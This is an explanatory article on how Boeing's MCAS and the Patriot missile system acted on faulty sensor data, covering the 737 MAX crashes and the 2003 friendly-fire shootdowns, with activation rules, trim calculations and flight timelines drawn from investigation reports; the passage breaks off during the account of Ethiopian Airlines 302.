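# Automated interventions on faulty sensor data: Boeing's MCAS and the Patriot friendly-fire incidents of 2003

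## The two systems and what happened

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is a function in the flight-control computers of the 737 MAX, an airliner Boeing began delivering in 2017. It pushes the aircraft's nose down, without a command from the pilots, when a sensor indicates that the wing is meeting the air at too steep an angle. Patriot is a US Army surface-to-air missile system. Its radar tracks aircraft and missiles, its software classifies them, and its launchers fire interceptors at those classified as hostile.

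In October 2018 and March 2019, two 737 MAX airliners crashed after MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to false readings from a single sensor, killing 346 people. During the invasion of Iraq in spring 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed two allied aircraft that the system had classified as incoming missiles, killing three aviators. The two systems have little in common technically, but in each case a fixed rule applied to bad input led towards a drastic action that trained people at the controls had some means of stopping.

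### The 737 MAX and its stabilizer

A hand held flat out of the window of a moving car rises when its front edge tilts up a little. If it tilts too far, it loses lift and the wind pushes it backwards. Wings behave in much the same way. The angle between a wing and the oncoming air is called the angle of attack (AOA). If the AOA grows too large, the wing stalls, which means it loses lift. The 737 MAX has two AOA sensors, one on each side of the forward fuselage, each with a small vane that aligns with the airflow.

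Pilots raise and lower the nose with the control column, which moves hinged surfaces at the tail called elevators. The elevators are part of a larger surface, the horizontal stabilizer, which also moves. It pivots through about 17 degrees, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on the Lion Air crash by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee. The stabilizer's setting, called the trim, holds the nose up or down without any force on the column. If the trim is wrong, the pilot has to keep applying force to the column, much as the driver of a car with badly aligned wheels has to keep pulling on the steering wheel to go straight. Near the end of the Ethiopian flight, the force on the column reached a calculated 110 pounds and the nose kept dropping, according to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8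 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022).

An electric motor moves the stabilizer on commands from the switches on the pilots' control wheels, the autopilot, and other automatic functions. The crew can also cut power to the motor and turn the trim wheels in the cockpit by hand. MCAS used this motor to move the stabilizer when the measured AOA passed a threshold in manual flight with the wing flaps retracted.

### What a Patriot battery does

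A Patriot fire unit, or battery, consists of a radar, a control station and launchers, and normally takes its direction from a battalion headquarters. Its task in Iraq was to stop tactical ballistic missiles, short-range weapons that follow an arc like a thrown stone and leave defenders minutes or less to respond. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, noted in its review of the system's performance that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in that war. A battery could, however, defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions, including the battery's own.

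Patriot did well at this task. The coalition deployed about 60 fire units, which engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they protected. The board counted eight of the engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. The batteries left another six missiles alone because of where they were going to land. A US Central Command spokesperson gave that figure for Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

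A battery crew cannot read the markings on an aircraft miles away in the dark, so armed forces rely on Identification Friend or Foe (IFF). The system sends a radio signal to the aircraft, and a transponder on board replies with a code. All coalition aircraft in Iraq used Mode 1 of IFF, which is unencrypted, unlike Mode 4 and the newer Mode 5.

Patriot also has two settings for the decision to fire. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory whose work on the system goes back to the late 1970s, describes them in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An absent or distracted operator therefore prevents the system from firing in semi-automatic mode but lets it fire in automatic mode.

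### The events

Armed forces call a mistaken attack on their own or allied forces friendly fire, or fratricide. Patriot figured in three such incidents in Iraq.

| Date | Aircraft | What happened | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night of 22–23 March 2003 | RAF Tornado ZG710 | A Patriot missile destroyed it as it returned to its base in Kuwait | 2 |
| 24 March 2003 | US F-16 | It fired an anti-radiation missile at a Patriot radar south of Najaf | 0 |
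| 2 April 2003 | US Navy F/A-18 | A Patriot missile destroyed it near Karbala | 1 |
| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air 610 (737 MAX) | It crashed into the Java Sea after leaving Jakarta | 189 |
| 10 March 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines 302 (737 MAX) | It crashed after leaving Addis Ababa | 157 |

Patriot shot down two aircraft in the three incidents, killing three aviators. The number three has caused some confusion. After the loss of the F/A-18, CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* described it as the third known time that a Patriot had failed to tell friend from enemy, a count that presumably includes the F-16 incident. In that incident, the battery's radar locked on to the jet and the jet fired on the battery, as Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reported at the time. The missile damaged the radar, which stood some distance from the rest of the battery, and nobody was hurt.

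Whether two losses is a high number depends on the comparison. Hawley compares them with the nine engagements of real missiles, so two of eleven engagements were mistakes. The Defense Science Board also considered the 41,000 flights that coalition aircraft made during the war. Most were presumably out of range of any Patriot, but enough were within range that even a very rare failure could be expected to occur.

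The term "automatic engagement", often applied to both shootdowns, fits the F/A-18 better than the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the RAF's board of inquiry, states that "the Patriot crew launched the missile" and that they had about one minute to decide. It does not name the operating mode, but two other sources give some reason to suspect that it was automatic. The Defense Science Board calls the operating protocol of the period "largely automatic", and in Hawley's account, commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by looking for a way to hold the launchers back while the system remained in automatic mode. The crew may therefore have had less choice than the British wording suggests. Still, the RAF board had statements from both American and British witnesses, so its version, in which software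 classified the aircraft and people fired, deserves the benefit of the doubt.

For the F/A-18 incident, Hawley describes a battalion-level officer who ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare, but the batteries below him were in automatic mode, so the order was enough to cause a launch. Central Command's investigation found that operators at two batteries and a command center had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to a December 2004 Washington Post article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The accounts are not flatly incompatible, since in both of them people believed a missile was coming, but they differ on where the mistake occurred.

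The public record on Patriot is thin. The Defense Science Board published only a summary of a secret report, and even with the secret material it often found too little data to establish exact causes. The two crash investigations produced far longer public documents, but these are also open to dispute. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB (2022), took the unusual step of publishing its own comments on the Ethiopian draft because the Ethiopian bureau had left them out of the final report.

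### Three kinds of faulty data

The phrase "faulty sensor data" covers three different failures here, and they do not yield to the same remedy.

On both airliners, the trouble began when the left sensor gave a wrong reading of the angle at which the wing met the air. Lion Air's left sensor was off by about 21 degrees. On the Ethiopian flight, the left reading shot up to 74.5 degrees while the right one stood at about 15. Both aircraft had a second sensor, and comparing the two readings could have exposed the error.

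The Patriot battery's radar was tracking a real aircraft, the Tornado, and nothing in the Ministry of Defence's summary suggests that it got the aircraft's position or speed wrong. But when the battery interrogated the track by IFF, it received no reply. The RAF board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, unknown to the two men on board, and thought a power failure was the most likely explanation. The lack of a reply could not distinguish an enemy missile from a friendly jet with a dead transponder, since neither sends one. A problem on the interrogating side can also prevent a reply. This battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1 and could interrogate only in Mode 4.

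In the F/A-18 case, if Hawley is right, electromagnetic interference between radars produced a track with no object behind it, and the system classified the track as a ballistic missile. The interceptor flew towards this nonexistent missile, and its own seeker found the Navy jet instead.

A second angle-of-attack vane can reveal a wrong reading, but determining which vane is faulty takes further information. A second radio for sending identification queries to aircraft would not have helped the Tornado, whose transponder had apparently failed. The Patriot battery needed independent information about which aircraft were flying where. A false track should be checked against another radar, preferably one that the interference does not reach.

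### From measurement to override

An ordinary fire-suppression system, such as one protecting a museum storeroom, has most of the important features of MCAS and Patriot. A detector measures smoke. A rule compares the reading with a threshold, and if the reading is above it, valves open and gas fills the room. A panel at the guard's desk shows what is happening, and a button lets the guard hold the gas back. Measurement, rule, action, display and override form a chain, and both MCAS and Patriot have all five links.

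The museum storeroom also illustrates most of the vocabulary. A false trigger releases the gas when there is no fire, and a missed trigger is a failure to release it when there is one. Lowering the threshold reduces missed triggers but increases false ones. A single-point trigger lets one detector release the gas without confirmation from a second. The system's authority is how much it may do before a person must agree, such as releasing gas in one room or the whole building. An override is any way for the guard to prevent, stop or reverse the release. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system reports or proposes without enough checking, as when a guard sees the panel light up and assumes there is a fire without looking through the door.

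On the 737 MAX as Boeing first delivered it, MCAS took its AOA from one vane at a time, so it was a single-point trigger in the strict sense. Its rule was to act when the AOA exceeded a threshold that varied with the aircraft's speed. The action was to move the stabilizer nose-down, and MCAS could repeat it five seconds after the pilots had trimmed against it. The display was spread across several cues. The trim wheels turned, the column shook to warn of a stall, and the captain's and first officer's instruments showed different speeds and altitudes, but KNKT found that neither the flight manual nor the crew's training contained any information about MCAS. The pilots could override MCAS with their trim switches and the switches that cut power to the stabilizer motor.

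In a Patriot battery, the radar and the IFF interrogator supply the measurements, the rule is a list of criteria for each class of threat, such as the shape of the flight path, and the action is a launch. The RAF board thought the criteria for anti-radiation missiles were much too broad, since a Tornado descending towards its own airfield met them, so bad data was only part of the trouble that night. The classification was not quite a single-point trigger, because it drew on the flight path as well as the lack of an IFF reply, and the board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented that classification. The display showed the crew the rule's output, a symbol that meant an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them, and the army had trained them to trust the system and engage early.

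In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot operator can prevent a launch simply by withholding permission. In automatic mode, the operator has to notice that something is wrong and intervene. In either mode, the missile can be aborted in flight. MCAS had no equivalent of the semi-automatic mode, so the pilots could respond only once the stabilizer was already moving. A Patriot crew cannot undo an engagement after the missile reaches its target, but a pilot can reverse a stabilizer movement as long as height and control remain, and the Lion Air captain did so more than a dozen times.

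## How MCAS turned one sensor reading into a nose-down command

Boeing originally developed MCAS to correct how the control column would feel to pilots. The 737 MAX has a new engine, the CFM LEAP-1B, with a larger fan than the previous-generation 737 NG's engine and a redesigned nacelle (engine housing). At a high AOA, a nacelle mounted ahead of the wing generates some lift, which tends to raise the nose further. KNKT reports that Boeing's tests and analysis during preliminary design indicated that the new engines would probably prevent the aircraft from meeting the handling requirements for certification.

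### Making the column heavier

The rules in question concern how hard a pilot must pull back on the column to tighten a turn. In level flight an aircraft's wings carry its weight, a load of 1 g, and in a turn they carry more. US certification rules require the force of the pull to increase with the load, and they forbid any range in which it increases so slowly that the pilot risks pulling too far. If the column grew lighter at a high AOA, a pilot who wanted a slightly tighter turn could get a much tighter one. KNKT also mentions a requirement that the column must not get lighter as the aircraft approaches a stall.

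For a commercial reason, Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like the NG that pilots qualified on the NG would need no simulator training for the MAX.

After studying several options, Boeing changed the aircraft's aerodynamics and added MCAS. It wrote MCAS as an extension of the Speed Trim System, existing software that moved the stabilizer to help hold the speed the pilots had set. When the stabilizer moves nose-down, the nose is less inclined to rise, and the pilot has to pull harder on the column to hold it in position. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), an international panel, later examined the aircraft's certification at the request of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes MCAS as using the stabilizer to change the feel of the column, not to trim the aircraft, and says the regulations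 had never accounted for this use.

In Boeing's view, if MCAS failed to activate, the pilot would feel a somewhat lighter control column in an unusual maneuver. Press accounts usually describe MCAS as protection against stalls instead. Reuters called it an "anti-stall system" in October 2019, and DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* says it reacted to a false indication that the aircraft was entering a stall. The label is understandable, since a high AOA leads to a stall, but other computers had the job of warning the pilots by shaking the control columns. According to JATR, Boeing also classed the complete loss of MCAS as a "minor" failure and set one in a thousand as the probability it could tolerate, which would be a strange standard for a device meant to save the aircraft from stalling.

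JATR was less sure that the label was wrong, and could not completely rule out that MCAS and its companion functions amounted to stall protection. In Boeing's stall tests with the flaps and landing gear up, the nose dropped, as it should in a stall. But the panel thought MCAS probably caused the drop by moving the stabilizer, whereas the rules call for a natural tendency of the aircraft. Whether the functions counted as stall protection depended on how the aircraft stalls without them, and the panel recommended that the FAA find out.

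For certification, Boeing had flown the aircraft with the Speed Trim System off, and therefore without MCAS, in turns of up to 1.6 g. It had also flown the aircraft towards a stall, but only until one second after the columns began to shake. JATR considered this too little evidence to justify letting crews continue after a failure of the system with no new limits on how they flew. While the panel was at work, Boeing flew tighter turns, to about 2 g, and found nothing unsafe. The aircraft therefore seems to have been manageable in a tight turn without MCAS, but its behavior in a full stall was still unresolved when the panel reported.

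### From fast turns to slow flight

The uncertainty about stalls comes from a change Boeing made during development. Boeing had originally designed the software for high-speed wind-up turns, in which the pilot steadily tightens the turn, raising both the load and the AOA. Airline pilots have little reason to fly this maneuver. In 2012, when Boeing first assessed the hazards of MCAS, the function could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees.

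Flight testing then showed that the Speed Trim System alone left the aircraft with unacceptable stall characteristics. In March 2016 Boeing decided to revise MCAS to improve stalls at low speed with the wings level and the flaps up. The new maximum was 2.5 degrees at low Mach numbers (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound) and fell to 0.65 degrees at high ones. After this revision, the label "anti-stall" fits MCAS better than it did in 2012, though Boeing never used it.

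MCAS had to move the stabilizer further in slow flight to have a similar effect. The stabilizer produces force by deflecting air, and at half the speed the same movement produces only about a quarter of the force.

The revision also removed a safeguard. JATR describes it as an extension to "the low-speed and 1g environment", which implies that MCAS had previously required a raised load factor as well as a high AOA. An airliner climbing away from an airport flies at close to 1 g, so a false AOA reading alone would presumably not have activated the original version there. After the revision, a single false reading could activate MCAS during an ordinary climb flown by hand with the flaps up.

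The panel's chairman, Christopher Hart, wrote in his covering letter that MCAS had evolved from a "relatively benign" system into a "much more aggressive" one. He asked whether poor communication was one reason people had missed the consequences. Boeing reassessed the hazard after the revision but left its rating unchanged.

### From the vane to the motor

Inside each AOA sensor, two electrical devices called resolvers measure how far the vane has turned. One sends its measurement to the computer that activates the column shaker. The other sends its own to an air data unit, which also receives air pressure and temperature and calculates the aircraft's speed and altitude. The air data unit corrects the AOA and passes it, with the Mach number, to the flight control computer on the same side of the aircraft. If the conditions for MCAS are met, that computer sends a nose-down command through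 the automatic trim circuit to the stabilizer motor.

The aircraft has two complete sets of this equipment up to the motor. Both flight control computers contain MCAS, but only one, the master, runs it on a given flight. The left computer becomes the master when the aircraft powers up, and the two then alternate from flight to flight. MCAS therefore used the left vane on the first flight after power-up, the right vane on the second, and so on. Lion Air 610 was the aircraft's first flight of the day, so MCAS took its AOA from the left vane, which was off by about 21 degrees.

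Because of this alternation, if an aircraft with a bad left vane stayed powered up between flights, MCAS could malfunction on one flight and work properly on the next without any repair. Switching the power off and on again would bring the bad vane back into use.

The master computer did not use the other vane because the rule did not require it. No system on the aircraft had found the right vane less reliable. MCAS shared the arrangement of the Speed Trim System, which also runs only in the master computer. JATR criticized Boeing for reusing data, architecture and assumptions from an earlier aircraft without examining closely enough whether they suited the new function. KNKT notes that Boeing could have given MCAS a second AOA input, but that the hazard rating it had assigned did not require one. Boeing has since made MCAS compare the two sensors before it acts, according to a company statement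 in Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report*.

The air data unit and the stall-warning computer both monitor the resolver circuits and discard a reading if they find a fault. This check catches a broken wire, but it can miss a sensor whose zero point is in the wrong place, because that sensor can send an electrically normal signal for the wrong angle. The flight recorder on Lion Air 610 logged no failure of the left AOA signal.

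Boeing also had to disable an older protection for MCAS. On every 737, switches at the base of the control system interrupt the trim motor when it moves the stabilizer against the pilot's pull or push on the column, so pulling back stops any nose-down trim. MCAS has to trim nose-down while the pilot is pulling, because its purpose is to make that pull heavier. Boeing therefore modified the switching on the first officer's side so that pulling back no longer interrupted the motor while MCAS was active. Pulling back, the most natural reaction to a dropping nose, could still raise the nose through the elevators, but it could not stop the stabilizer.

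### The activation rule

The rule below follows KNKT's description of MCAS as Boeing first delivered it, except that the rate of movement comes from JATR. Here, "armed" means ready to issue a command.

```
IF   MCAS is armed
AND  the aircraft is in the air, flaps up, autopilot off
AND  AOA from the master computer's own side > threshold(Mach)
THEN move the stabilizer nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second
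     for a distance that depends on AOA and Mach
     (at most 2.5 degrees at low Mach, 0.65 at high Mach)
     then stop; MCAS is no longer armed

IF   AOA falls below the reset threshold
THEN move the stabilizer back to where it started
     and arm MCAS

IF   a pilot uses the electric trim switches
THEN stop, and move the stabilizer as the pilot commands
     5 seconds later, arm MCAS
```

The rule works sensibly in the situation Boeing had in mind. A pilot flying slowly by hand with the flaps up pulls the nose too high, and the AOA passes the threshold. MCAS trims nose-down, which makes the column heavier to pull. The pilot eases off, the nose comes down, and the AOA drops. MCAS then returns the stabilizer to its starting position. MCAS's action lowers the AOA that triggered it, much as a heater warms a room until the thermostat switches it off.

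A false reading breaks this loop. If the vane reads 21 degrees too high, MCAS can keep commanding the nose down, and the nose can drop a long way before the reading falls below the threshold.

Pilots could stop MCAS with their trim switches, but doing so also rearmed it, and if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS issued another command. Boeing had assumed that pilots would use the switches to return the aircraft fully to neutral trim, in which case each command would start from the same position and MCAS could move the stabilizer no more than 2.5 degrees from neutral. If pilots trimmed back only part of the way, the next command started from where they had stopped, and the total could exceed 2.5 degrees because the limit applied only to each individual command.

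In its review of the aircraft, the FAA (2021) listed the use of a single angle-of-attack sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated commands after an MCAS reset as the second.

### Adding up the commands

The cockpit trim scale runs from 0 (fully nose-down) to about 17, and one unit equals one degree of stabilizer movement. The Lion Air captain had kept control of the aircraft by holding the trim above 5 units. It was at 5.4 while he was handing over to the first officer, so 5.4 is a reasonable starting point.

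At low Mach, one full MCAS command moves the stabilizer 2.5 degrees nose-down. At 0.27 degrees per second, this takes a little over nine seconds and leaves the trim at 2.9 units. If the pilots never touch their trim switches, the stabilizer stays there and they have to hold a heavy control column. Even if the false reading persists, MCAS cannot issue a second command until a pilot uses the trim switches.

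A short press of the pilots' trim switches is enough, however. With the flaps up, the switches move the stabilizer at 0.2 degrees per second, and MCAS moves it about a third faster. The table gives the trim setting after each pair of movements, one full MCAS command followed by one nose-up input from the pilot.

| Pilot's nose-up trim after each command | After the first command and input | After the second | After the third |
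|---|---|---|---|
| A brief touch (effectively 0°) | 2.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 seconds (0.6°) | 3.5 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 10 seconds (2.0°) | 4.9 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| 12.5 seconds (2.5°) | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

If the pilot only touches the trim switch briefly after each command, the third command moves the stabilizer just 0.4 degrees before it reaches the end of the scale. The whole sequence takes about half a minute, including the five-second pauses. A pilot who presses the switch for three seconds each time may feel that the aircraft is responding, but still loses 1.9 degrees per round. To undo a full command, the pilot has to hold the switch for 12.5 seconds, about three seconds longer than MCAS took to make the movement.

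MCAS is much easier to counter if the pilot interrupts it early. After three seconds, it has moved the stabilizer 0.81 degrees, which about four seconds of nose-up trim will undo. MCAS commands nose-down trim again five seconds after the pilot stops trimming, so a pilot who responds this way each time repeats the cycle about every 12 seconds. The pattern on Lion Air 610 was similar. In roughly the last seven minutes of the flight, after the crew had retracted the flaps for the last time, the flight recorder registered at least 26 automatic nose-down commands, or about one every 16 seconds, and at least 34 nose-up inputs by the pilots.

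Under its original limit of 0.6 degrees per command, MCAS would have moved the trim much less. Three commands with only brief trim inputs from the pilots in between would have taken the trim from 5.4 to 3.6 units, slightly less nose-down than the enlarged MCAS would have left it after one command and a three-second correction. This comparison understates the old version's effect a little, because Boeing designed it for high speeds, where each degree has more effect.

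The certification flights that tested whether pilots could handle an out-of-trim aircraft used the same figure of 0.6 degrees. The rule prescribes three seconds of trim movement, and Boeing used the pilots' trim rate of 0.2 degrees per second. JATR pointed out that a failure could move the stabilizer at the faster MCAS rate, which would have made the test condition 0.81 degrees, still less than a third of one full MCAS command.

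The recorder data from the end of the Lion Air flight shows that the pilots' nose-up trim inputs did not offset MCAS's commands. A few seconds after the handover began, MCAS ran for eight seconds at 0.25 degrees per second and moved the trim from 5.4 to 3.4 units. The first officer trimmed it back to 3.6, about one second of input at the pilots' rate. MCAS issued more commands, and the nose-up inputs made in response were shorter than the commands. The pull on the column rose to 103 pounds, but the aircraft kept descending. The descent became rapid when the trim reached about 1.5 units, and the trim was close to zero when the recording stopped.

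## The false readings on the Lion Air and Ethiopian flights

Engineers in Denpasar, Bali, fitted the left AOA sensor to the Lion Air aircraft on the evening of 28 October 2018. The aircraft flew twice with it, and both crews faced the same false reading and nose-down commands. The first crew landed in Jakarta late that night, and the second, on Lion Air 610, crashed the next morning.

### The replacement sensor

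Lion Air replaced the sensor because the old one was failing, though the aircraft could detect the failure. According to the maintenance log, warning flags replaced the speed and altitude figures on the captain's display during a flight from Tianjin in China to Manado on 26 October. The flags appear when the air data unit marks its output as invalid, and they came back on several flights over the next two days. KNKT found in the recorder data that the left-hand figures first disappeared during cruise, when the measured air temperature had fallen to about −20 °C, and stayed missing until landing.

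Engineers in Manado and Denpasar ran self-tests, which passed, though sometimes only after they reset the circuit breakers. One fault-finding procedure called for a wiring check, which the engineer in Manado skipped because of rain and the risk of lightning. After the crash, investigators took the old sensor to its manufacturer, Collins Aerospace, and found an intermittent break in the wiring of one of its two resolvers. The resolver worked when warm and failed when cooler. With this sensor installed, the captain lost some of his instrument readings, but the computers rejected the bad signal. The replacement sensor sent a signal that appeared valid but gave the wrong angle.

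The replacement was a used sensor that had been removed from the right side of a Malindo Air 737-900ER in August 2017, again because of speed and altitude flags. It went to Xtra Aerospace, a repair shop in Florida, which attributed the fault to an eroded vane. The shop took the sensor apart, fitted a new vane, calibrated and tested the unit, and recorded the results as satisfactory on its work order. Apart from shipping, the sensor then stayed in storage until it was needed in Denpasar almost a year later.

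KNKT concluded that the repair had left the sensor miscalibrated. It based this on records and flight data, because searchers identified no fragment of the sensor in the wreckage. The recorder held data from 19 flights, and the left and right AOA readings differed by about 21 degrees only on the last two. The difference stayed constant throughout both flights, as one would expect from a sensor whose zero point was wrong but not from a loose connection.

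The column shaker and MCAS depend on different resolvers, yet both responded as if the angle of attack were too high, which suggests that the two resolvers shared the error. A fault in one resolver's wiring would not normally affect both, but a mistake in aligning or calibrating the whole unit could. Xtra Aerospace was the last workshop known to have opened the unit.

The shop's final test should have caught an error of 21 degrees. The next chance to catch it came in Denpasar, where the maintenance manual required a test after installation. The recommended method uses a special fixture, which Denpasar did not have. The manual also permits turning the vane fully up, to the center and fully down, and checking the angle shown by the stall-warning computer at each position. A sensor with a fixed offset should give a wrong reading at least at the center.

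The engineer did not write down the figures. He gave KNKT photographs that he said showed the captain's display after the replacement and the stall-warning computer during the test. The clock on the captain's display showed a time before the new sensor had arrived, and the photographs of the computer came from another aircraft. The engineer may still have done the test, but the photographs do not support his account.

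His remaining checks could not have exposed the offset. He dripped water on the vane to see whether its heater worked, and he ran a built-in test that reported no current faults. The pilots could not usefully compare the two vanes at the gate either, because AOA readings mean little without air flowing past the aircraft.

### 28 October: Denpasar to Jakarta

The aircraft left Denpasar that night as flight LNI043, with a third pilot in the cockpit. The captain's control column began to shake and didn't stop until Jakarta. On average, the captain's airspeed and altitude readings differed from the first officer's by 15 knots and 1,000 feet. The following sequence is from the KNKT data.

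| Stage of flight | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 1,700 feet | The crew retracted the flaps |
| About 1,800 feet | The first officer engaged the autopilot, which stayed on for about a minute |
| After the autopilot disengaged | Automatic nose-down commands and the crew's nose-up inputs alternated |
| About 5,000 feet | During an attempt to re-engage the autopilot, the trim moved nose-down, the aircraft descended and sped up, and the column grew heavier |
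| About 10,000 feet | Electric trim stopped; a last automatic command moved nothing |
| About 17,000 feet | Electric trim worked again, and several more commands and inputs moved the stabilizer before it stopped for good |
| The rest of the flight | The trim changed without any electric command |

An automatic command that fails to move the stabilizer shows that someone has cut the power to the trim motor. The crew seem to have cut the power, restored it, seen the trouble return and cut it again. This amounted to a test, since the unwanted trim occurred only when the motor had power. They then flew for well over an hour using the trim wheel and landed at their planned destination.

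It is harder to establish from the recorders how much of this the third pilot contributed. The cockpit voice recorder, which divers later recovered, held only about two hours of sound, all of it presumably from the following morning. A pilot with no flying duties must have helped, if only because he could watch the trim wheels while the other two were busy. But the captain of Lion Air 610 also sought a third person's help. About three minutes before the end of the flight, he had an engineer called to the cockpit who was traveling as a passenger and was not qualified on the MAX. Soon afterwards, the captain asked someone to look at what was happening.

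After landing, the crew of the earlier flight reported in the maintenance log that the speed and altitude readings had disagreed after take-off and that a light marked FEEL DIFF PRESS had come on. Both problems were side effects of the wrong AOA reading. The air data unit uses the AOA to correct its pressure readings, so a wrong AOA makes the speed and altitude readings wrong too. The light comes on when a system that stiffens the control column at a high AOA has been running for more than 30 seconds.

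The log entry did not mention that the column shaker had stayed on, that the trim had kept running nose-down, or that switches had stopped the trim. An engineer in Jakarta therefore worked on the symptoms. He flushed the left air-pressure lines, cleaned an electrical connector on the computer that controls the feel of the column, ran tests that passed, and released the aircraft at 2:30 a.m. KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) calls the entry incomplete and notes that the fault was not repaired.

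A fuller entry might not have led him to the sensor, but it would have described an aircraft that had pushed its own nose down, and the next crew might have recognized the problem. The voice recorder picked up no discussion of the previous flight's troubles as the crew prepared to leave.

### Lion Air 610

The captain, who was flying, told the first officer during preparations that he had the flu. The first officer had not been due to fly that day and had received a call at four in the morning. The aircraft took off at 23:20 UTC, or 6:20 in Jakarta.

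The 21-degree difference was present during the take-off run. The captain's column began to shake as the nose lifted, and within about half a minute the first officer had called out that the speeds disagreed, and then that the altitudes did. The first officer asked whether the captain wanted to return to the airport and got no answer. The captain asked for the emergency steps for unreliable airspeed, which was reasonable given what he could see.

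| Time (UTC) | What happened | Trim (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 23:22:33 | Flaps fully up; MCAS trims nose-down for about 10 seconds | 6.1 to 3.8 |
| 23:22:41 | The captain asks for the flaps again and then trims nose-up | 4.7 |
| 23:25:27 | Flaps fully up for the second time; MCAS starts again | – |
| 23:30:48 | The captain asks the first officer to take control | 4.8 |
| 23:31:00 | MCAS runs for 8 seconds | 5.4 to 3.4 |
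| 23:31:27 | MCAS runs for 8 seconds | 1.3 afterwards |
| 23:31:43 | MCAS runs for 4 seconds | 0.3 afterwards |
| 23:31:54 | The recording ends | near 0 |

After the first MCAS command, the aircraft sank at up to 3,570 feet per minute and lost about 600 feet. The crew then extended the flaps again, which disabled MCAS for almost three minutes. Some automatic nose-down trim movements still occurred in this period, mostly for a second or two, presumably from the ordinary Speed Trim function. The crew then retracted the flaps in two steps. The voice recorder captured no discussion of the decision, and nothing suggests that either pilot had connected the flaps with the trim.

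From then on MCAS issued 26 commands, 21 while the captain was flying and five after he handed over control. It had also issued one before the crew extended the flaps again, for a total of 27. The totals below are sums of the durations in KNKT's chronology, which attributes a few of the earlier inputs only to "the flight crew".

| | Captain flying | First officer flying |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS commands | 21 | 5 |
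| Total MCAS movement | about 96 seconds | about 24 seconds |
| Total nose-up trim against it | about 120 seconds | about 10 seconds |
| Trim after the pilot's inputs | mostly 5.0 to 6.3 | from about 3.5 to near 0 |

The captain interrupted most MCAS commands well before they finished, then held his trim switch for longer than MCAS had been running. His switches moved the trim more slowly than MCAS did, so he needed roughly 130 seconds of trimming to cancel 96 seconds of MCAS commands. He came close, and the trim drifted only slightly over more than five minutes. But he was doing this by hand every 15 seconds, and he never cut power to the trim motor.

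Meanwhile, the first officer was talking to controllers and looking for the unreliable-airspeed checklist. At one point he reported that he could not find it. When he found it, he spent several minutes reading it aloud. The captain had tried to give him control much earlier, at 23:22:14, but the first officer had asked him to stand by.

After the handover, the first officer began with three seconds of nose-up trim, which brought the setting to 5.4. KNKT's account includes the captain's request that he take control and the reply "I have control", but no warning that the aircraft needed constant trimming. The first officer's later trim inputs were too short to keep up with MCAS, and over about half a minute the required pull rose from 65 to 82 pounds and then to 93. He told the captain that the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was arranging an altitude with the controller, said it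 was OK. Ten seconds later the aircraft was at about 3,500 feet and falling at more than 10,000 feet per minute.

### Ethiopian Airlines 302

On the Ethiopian aircraft, both angle-of-attack vanes gave normal readings during the take-off run. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau reconstructed the flight from the data and voice recorders, which French specialists had read out at Le Bourget. The captain had 8,122 flying hours and the first officer 361.

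| Time (UTC) | What happened | Trim (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 05:38:44 | Left AOA starts to diverge, then jumps to 74.5°; right AOA stays near 15°; the captain's column starts to shake | 5.6 |
| 05:38:48 | Master caution and anti-ice lights come on | – |
| 05:39:23 | The autopilot engages at the third attempt | 5.6, then 4.6 |
| 05:39:45 | The captain orders the flaps up | – |
| 05:39:56 | The autopilot disconnects itself | 4.6 |
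| 05:40:00 | First MCAS command, 9 seconds | 2.1 afterwards |
| 05:40:14 | The captain trims nose-up for 2 seconds | 2.3 |
| 05:40:22 | Second MCAS command; the captain interrupts it after 7 seconds and trims nose-up for 9 | 2.3 afterwards |
| 05:40:38 | The crew cut power to the trim motor | 2.3 |
| 05:40:43 | Third MCAS command; the stabilizer does not move | 2.3 |
| 05:43:11 | Power is back on; two brief nose-up inputs | 2.3 |
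| 05:43:21 | Fourth MCAS command, about 5 seconds | 1.0 afterwards |
| 05:43:44 | The recordings end | – |

The autopilot lowered the nose on this flight before MCAS did. The left stall-warning computer used the false AOA to calculate a minimum safe speed higher than the aircraft's actual speed, so the autopilot trimmed nose-down to accelerate. The aircraft stopped climbing and began to sink about 1,500 feet above the airfield, and the autopilot switched itself off because it had failed to make the intended climb. Four seconds later the flaps were up, and MCAS began to trim nose-down.

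The false reading also affected engine thrust. It corrupted the left airspeed, and when the flight management computer detected that the left and right airspeeds disagreed, it stopped sending valid commands to the automatic throttle. Thrust stayed close to its take-off setting for most of the flight.

The first MCAS command moved the trim from 4.6 to 2.1, the full 2.5 degrees. The captain's first correction lasted two seconds and recovered 0.2. During the second command he held the switch for nine seconds, just long enough to return the trim to 2.3. The first officer then twice suggested the cutout switches, and the captain told him to use them. The switches prevented the third command from moving the stabilizer, but left it well nose-down of its take-off setting.

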